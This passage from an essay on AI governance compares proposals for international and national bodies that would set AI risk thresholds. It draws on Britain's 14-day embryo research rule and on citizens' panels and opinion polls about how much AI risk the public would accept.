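The idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA came partly from the industry. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed one in spring 2023, and Guterres soon supported it (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment expected several overlapping institutions instead. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) described a possible body that would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

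In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, revived the idea of an international body to oversee AI development. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Leaders and ministers from the European Commission and 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, signed the joint statement. By the end of October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

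The signatories want mandatory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they also ask United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses "agreed-upon thresholds". That wording implies that governments would choose the thresholds, but it does not specify a number, a voting rule or a role for scientists.

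It also sets a weak consequence for crossing a threshold. Governments would meet and could agree to a pause, but if the decision required consensus, the developer's own government could block it. A stronger treaty would require the developer to stop first and let governments decide when it could resume.

The comparison with the IAEA is also of limited help, because the agency's fullest inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI, who would have the most secrets to protect and would be best able to refuse inspection.

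Canada's idea of a "technology stability board" is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20, a group of the largest economies, created in 2009 to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The Financial Stability Board works by consensus, and its members apply its standards through their own laws. Before the Canadian minister raised his version, Eurasia Group, a consultancy, had proposed a technocratic "Geotechnology Stability Board" that would work with national regulators and react when AI caused disruption.

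Under that model, officials would agree on thresholds and national regulators would enforce them. Ministers could still overrule their own officials, so the board would not be a guardian in Dahl's sense. But voters would find it hard to see who had argued for what, and most countries would have no seat on it. No government has committed to a detailed plan.

Britain did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish statement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, which makes it a better place than the G7 to reach the main developers. Burnham has proposed an agreement, not an agency, so the leaders or their national regulators would presumably set any thresholds. G20 declarations need consensus and are not legally binding. SCSP, an American think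 tank, had earlier suggested a G20 forum to agree on standards that national regulators could adopt voluntarily.

The heads of several AI companies prefer a US body to an international one. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and a board with a majority of independent technical experts would run it. It would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks up to 30 days before release, and testing would be voluntary at first. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

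| Proposal | Main backers | Who would set thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| International agency | Norway, Finland and more than 20 other governments | Governments, by a method they have yet to choose |
| Technology stability board | Canada's AI minister | Probably officials and regulators, by consensus |
| G20 compact | Britain's prime minister | Probably leaders or their national regulators |
| American standards body | Heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Technical experts under US oversight |

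Hassabis's proposed body could start soonest, because it needs only one government and a few companies, but it would have the weakest claim to authority outside America. He wants its tests to apply to frontier models from any country. A Chinese developer or an Indian user would then be subject to limits chosen by American-backed experts and would have no way to change them.

### What the United States and China have said

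The United States disputes the United Nations' right to decide. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The criticism overstates the powers of the panel, which can't regulate anything, but is a clearer sign of how the United States would respond to a body that could regulate.

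The American position can be defended on the grounds that voters in the United States can remove their government if it mishandles AI, but have no such power over an international agency. A defender of the agency can reply that Kenyans have no power over the American government either. If a model can harm people in both countries, neither country's voters have an exclusive right to set its limits.

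China wants a larger role for the United Nations and for developing countries, but has not backed international capability thresholds. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In the February debate, its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a "core issue". China did not sign the September statement either. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI safer than technical barriers do. That view is hard to reconcile with a limit on releasing powerful models.

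Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, concluded from that summer's meetings that US and Chinese approaches were moving further apart by August 2026. A treaty that depended on both countries could be delayed for years.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr therefore want "middle powers" to begin without them. In a commentary that PYMNTS summarises, they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. They hope for agreement on red lines at a summit in Geneva in June 2027. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some experts would like Canada to lead such a group.

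The Montreal Protocol gives this plan some support. Its parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Market access is a weaker tool for AI. A developer could withdraw its product from the coalition's countries and keep training, and an escaped model or an engineered virus could still reach those countries. The plan would work best if the coalition's market was too large for developers to give up. India and Japan would make it much larger, but neither had signed the September statement when the Dutch government published it.

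## Limits set through parliaments and citizens' panels

In Britain it is a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A government committee proposed this limit in 1984 and Parliament enacted it in 1990, although people disagreed deeply about whether to allow embryo experiments at all. The limit has lasted 36 years. It shows that an elected body can set a precise limit on scientific research without first settling the moral argument behind it.

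### The Warnock committee

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in July 1978. The technique left spare embryos that researchers could study. In 1982, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into what the law should allow.

The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists 16 members. Six were doctors, and a seventh, Anne McLaren, directed a research unit on mammalian development. The other nine were three people who worked in the law, two social workers, a theologian, the director of a trust in Devon, the chair of a Welsh health authority and Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee. The government chose them to cover many professions and religious traditions, so they were more varied than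 a scientific panel but not a random sample of the public.

The members declined to say when life or personhood begins. They thought the question looked factual but that answering it required moral judgements too. They asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo, so that people who disagreed about what an embryo is could at least discuss the same practical proposals.

They also accepted that they could not derive a limit from biology, because an embryo develops continuously and no stage matters more than another. But they agreed that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety. Organisations and individuals had proposed several limits.

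| Proposed limit | Supporters or reason |
|---|---|
| Start of implantation in the womb, about day 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
| End of implantation, days 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association |
| Day 17, when early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| A few days before day 22 or 23, when the neural tube begins to close | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

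The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a line of cells from which the body starts to take shape, appears at about day 15. Two streaks sometimes form, and this is the last point at which one embryo can become identical twins. These facts supported a limit at about that time only because the members had decided that becoming an individual mattered more than being able to feel pain. The same facts would have supported a limit of about 20 days if they had decided the opposite.

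Warnock later defended using a number as the limit. "Everyone can count up to 14", she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, and everyone can keep and examine records. She admitted that the limit was partly arbitrary, though the members had not picked it at random.

Three members opposed all research on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. If everyone who recorded no dissent agreed with the majority, the committee was 13 to 3 in favour of research and 9 to 7 in favour of creating embryos for it. The doctors and McLaren divided 5 to 2 for creating embryos, while the other nine members divided 5 to 4 against. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a committee of medical specialists would have had a much larger majority for creating embryos,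 and that its report would not have shown how divided other people were.

### How Parliament enacted the limit

Parliament could easily have banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, but opponents used up the time available, so it did not become law. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the 14-day limit while the government consulted.

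In April 1990 the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on human embryos up to 14 days old. The parties let their members vote according to conscience. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license each project. More than half of its members must come from outside medicine and embryo research.

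Supporters of research had five years between the votes to change minds. Scientists and patients formed a campaign group, and shortly before the 1990 vote doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. Some scientists also began to call an embryo less than 14 days old a "pre-embryo", which critics saw as an attempt to make research sound less troubling. Parliament's decision had more democratic authority than the committee's report, but specialists still influenced how politicians understood the question.

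### Why opponents could live with it

Many opponents never thought the limit was right. Someone who believes an embryo has the same right to life as a child cannot approve of destroying an embryo on day 13. But opponents could obey the law, and they had reasons to prefer it to the alternatives. No statute had limited the research before 1990, but now researchers needed a licence and risked prosecution if they went past day 14.

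Opponents also had a fair chance to win. They sat on the committee, published their dissents, came close to securing a ban in 1985, and could try again after any election. An invited group of experts cannot give people this kind of reason to respect its decisions, however good its judgement.

A fixed number of days helped because neither side had to trust the other's interpretation. An inspector can compare a laboratory's records with a calendar. An AI capability threshold is much harder to check, because testing a model takes more judgement. British law reduces the reliance on judgement by pairing a biological sign with a fixed number of days. Embryo research must stop when the primitive streak appears or at 14 days, whichever is earlier. An AI law could similarly require safeguards once a model passes either a compute threshold or a capability test, so that developers could not avoid the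 rule just by disputing the test.

The limit also did not restrict scientists' work at first, because in the 1980s nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anywhere near 14 days. The law gave opponents a firm barrier while prohibiting only experiments that were not yet possible. An AI threshold would be easier to agree on for the same reason if legislators set it before any developer had a model close to it.

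### Recent pressure to extend it

Researchers first came close to the limit in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of it. Extending the limit would let them study a later period of development and some causes of miscarriage.

The regulator, the HFEA, now wants to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research. When it recommended changing the law, its chief executive, Peter Thompson, cited scientific advances since 1990. The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, and that others think scientists should learn more from the first 14 days before asking for more time. It can only recommend changes, and Parliament has not changed the rule.

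The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British research centre, began a review in 2025 to inform any new law. Its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) describes how the council invited more than 100 people from across the country to learn about the rule and discuss possible changes. The council also held conversations with groups that medical researchers often overlook. Its minutes of the project's oversight group record "strong alignment in values and principles" between the two exercises, but people can share principles and still prefer different limits.

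More than four decades after Warnock's committee split over whether to let scientists create embryos for research, Dutch politicians were about as evenly divided. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to allow it, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The law keeps the committee's 14-day limit.

This durability does not prove that 14 days is the right limit. Once many countries have adopted a number, politicians have to justify changing it but not keeping it. An AI threshold that lasted as long would probably be obsolete. An embryo at day 14 is the same today as it was in 1984, but the danger from a model that writes working cyberattacks depends on defences and tools that change every year.

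### What deliberation does to people's views

The prominent people on Warnock's committee worked for two years. Researchers can study whether a group of ordinary citizens could handle such a question in a few days.

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed deliberative polling. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material that opposing sides have checked, and meets for a few days. They talk in small groups with a moderator, question competing experts, and answer the questionnaire again. In the best designs, a separate group answers both questionnaires without meeting, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

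In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together 523 registered voters in Texas for *America in One Room* and compared them with a group of 844. Participants discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The share of Republicans who wanted to send all undocumented immigrants home fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Many of the largest party differences narrowed, and the comparison group changed far less.

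In 2017 the South Korean government asked a citizens' panel a more technical question, whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and selected 500, of whom 471 completed a month of study and a three-day meeting. By the end, members answered about twice as many factual questions correctly as at the start. At first 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. The final vote was 59.5% to 40.5% for finishing them, though a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

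These results show that ordinary people can learn enough to change their minds on a complicated subject, but not that their new views are better. The participants also volunteered for several days of discussion, so they may be more open to persuasion than people who didn't volunteer.

A panel's design matters as much as its members' willingness to talk. In a Colorado experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, liberals discussed climate change and two other issues only with liberals, and conservatives only with conservatives. Within these groups, people's views became more extreme and more uniform. A group of AI researchers with similar outlooks could have the same problem, and technical skill would not protect them.

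### Citizens' panels on AI

In 2019 two English citizens' juries, with 18 members each, spent five days weighing the accuracy of an AI system against its ability to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for choosing job applicants and dealing with offenders. The jurors treated the same technical trade-off differently depending on what was at stake.

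The People's Panel on AI, organised in London by the non-profit Connected by Data in 2023, had only 11 members. In 2024 Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen residents to advise on how the European Union should approach AI. The largest exercise, which Stanford University ran for Meta in 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, but the participants voted on statements online and did not meet.

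None of these exercises asked people to set a capability threshold or a tolerable risk of catastrophe. The English juries came closest because they had to choose between levels of performance. Less prominent panels may have gone further, but no government has adopted a threshold from such a panel.

Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. These are reasonable questions for the public, but they also pose little risk to the company paying for the answers. An independent body would have to ask the public how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to stop.

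Such a panel is practical. In the invented pathogen example, its members could choose between a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 after hearing how much each limit would delay medicines and reduce income. The Cambridge review board of 1976 handled a comparable task with expert advice.

### How much AI risk people say they would accept

Opinion polls come closer to measuring what risk the public would tolerate. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. In it, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human life.

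The last answer is the most informative because it includes a large benefit. A government that allowed a 1% risk for a smaller benefit could expect at least half of these respondents to object. But the answers don't supply a threshold, so a legislature would still have to choose one. People who would wait ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5% may not consider 0.5% acceptable, and the other half would accept 1%, which shows how widely individuals disagree.

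In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so a limit would need another unit, such as a year or a day. A limit of 1 in 30 million per year is 365 times stricter than the same limit per day, and respondents probably had neither in mind.

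Noetel gets his headline figure of 4,000 by comparing this expectation with experts' forecasts of catastrophe. He illustrates it with five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 300 people per plane, that would kill roughly 550,000 people a year, compared with about 150 on real flights. The comparison converts a small chance of an enormous disaster into a steady yearly loss, and many people would not regard the two as the same. It also compares what the public wants with what experts expect. Nobody asked the experts how much risk they would accept, so the gap is not a disagreement between the two groups.

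Australian attitudes to AI have become more negative. In 2024, 52% of people polled by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, thought AI's risks "to society" outweighed its potential benefits. The institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 64% in the latest poll. The question covers everything from lost jobs to faked videos, so the rise is weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk Australians would tolerate.

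American polls also find widespread worry. Bryson Gillette, a consultancy, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. According to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds thought advanced AI had at least a 61% chance of causing "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. That condition probably raised the figure, because a lack of proper safeguards already suggests danger.

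### Whom people trust to decide

Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When made to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. In the United States, 65% of 1,330 adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

People can want more regulation without wanting politicians to choose the limits. When Gallup and the think tank SCSP surveyed Americans in 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Nearly three-quarters wanted independent experts to run safety tests, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. This fits the division of labour described earlier, but the question covered who should run the tests, not who should choose the limits.

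A few studies have asked the public and AI experts the same questions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in 2025. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public and AI experts about rules for AI systems that might have experiences of their own.

| Question | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
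| Pew: more worried that government regulation will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| Pew: little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*: regulate such systems immediately | 66% | 41% |

Experts are far more optimistic than the public about what AI will do, but the two groups have similar doubts about those in charge. This weakens the argument that people distrust AI companies only because they don't understand the technology. The wider gap in the last row concerns a speculative kind of AI, and 40% of the researchers actively disagreed with immediate regulation. That gap is poor evidence of what either group thinks about biological or cyber thresholds.

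In an older survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents chose whether companies, national governments, or a combination of treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations should manage the risks of advanced AI. Both registered voters and AI experts preferred the international option. That gives proposals for a global body some public support, but the option grouped the United Nations with Greenpeace, so people who chose it may have had very different institutions in mind.

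### Low knowledge and the power of organisers

Most people know little about how AI models work. That matters less than it may seem when they are choosing how much risk to tolerate, but they need to understand the difference between a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance. Small probabilities are hard to picture, and poll respondents have only a few seconds to try. The British nuclear regulator's comparisons with traffic accidents and coalmining would help, and a citizens' panel has time to consider them.

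Estimates of danger also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, the median audience member put the risk of an AI catastrophe between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question. People who attend an evening event on AI risk are not typical of the public, so a government that took advice from whoever turned up would hear from an unrepresentative group, as it would if it relied on signatures to an open letter. Choosing panel members by lot largely avoids this problem.

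Organisers also have subtler influence because they choose the question, the witnesses and the reading. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics used nine fictional conversations to present three possible futures for the 14-day rule. In one conversation, a father and daughter disagree about faith and embryo research. Stories make the choice vivid, but a writer can easily make one character more sympathetic than another.

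Care Not Killing, which campaigns against assisted dying, said the council's earlier jury on the subject failed "the impartiality test", according to SPUC's *Citizens’ jury that backed assisted suicide law not “impartial”, campaigners warn*. Of the 28 members who took part in the final vote, 17 had favoured a change in the law at the start, and 20 did so after 24 hours of evidence. British polls usually find majority support for a change, so an evenly split jury would have misrepresented the public. But Care Not Killing's complaint would have had less force if opponents had helped to choose the witnesses.

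The South Korean panel is the best counterexample to the claim that organisers get the answer they want. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop building the reactors, but the panel voted to finish them and he accepted the result. An AI panel could gain similar trust if developers and their critics both approved its briefing material and neither paid for it.

A small panel also cannot substitute for a national vote. Even a perfectly random group of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a group of 28 has one of about 19. The three extra votes on the assisted-dying jury are therefore almost no evidence of how the whole country would vote. The reasons members give are more useful to a minister, because a parliament can test them in debate before it decides.

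### Slow parliaments

Six years passed between Warnock's report and the Act. With a similar delay, an AI threshold proposed in 2020 would have become law in 2026, after the release of every version of ChatGPT. Legislation in the United States faces additional obstacles. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects a strong AI bill to remain difficult to pass even after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past the filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. The companies' lobbying, described earlier, is another obstacle.

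Legislatures can act quickly when they see an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. The Act gave ministers very wide powers after little debate, and such a rushed process is a poor way to make a permanent decision about risk. The embryo case shows a more careful method. The voluntary licensing body applied the proposed limit from 1985, so research was under some control while politicians argued. A government could do the same with a provisional AI threshold if it also set a date for a parliamentary vote. But the interim embryo limit worked partly because scientists could not yet reach it, whereas developers may cross an AI threshold before the vote.

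Warnock's committee saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast" where the public had no clear consensus. Legislating slowly on embryo research carried few risks to people outside the laboratory, but a long wait for consensus on AI exposes the public to whatever risk developers have chosen in the meantime.

### People abroad and in the future

The Warnock committee made recommendations only for the United Kingdom, and thought countries with different moral and legal traditions should form their own views before attempting a common approach. Many countries later adopted the 14-day limit, as Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* describes. Leaving the decision to each country worked because looser embryo rules in one country do not endanger its neighbours. A national parliament is not enough for AI, since one country's looser rules might put others at risk.

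Citizens' panels can cross borders more easily than parliaments can. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery and presented their conclusions at the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. The selection took population into account, so people in India and China had far more weight than they have in the General Assembly. But governments had not promised to follow the results, and the 100 members had no authority to make decisions for the world's eight billion people. Such a panel could tell treaty negotiators how people in different countries weigh the risks of AI, but the negotiators would still need their own parliaments' approval.

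Future people cannot take part in any panel, though an AI catastrophe could prevent them from existing and an unnecessary ban could leave them poorer. In Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, researchers asked some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060. These residents gave more weight to long-term needs than the others. The exercise can remind people of interests they would otherwise neglect, but participants still have to guess what their descendants would want, as do elected politicians and experts. The most any of them can do is avoid choices that later generations could not undo.
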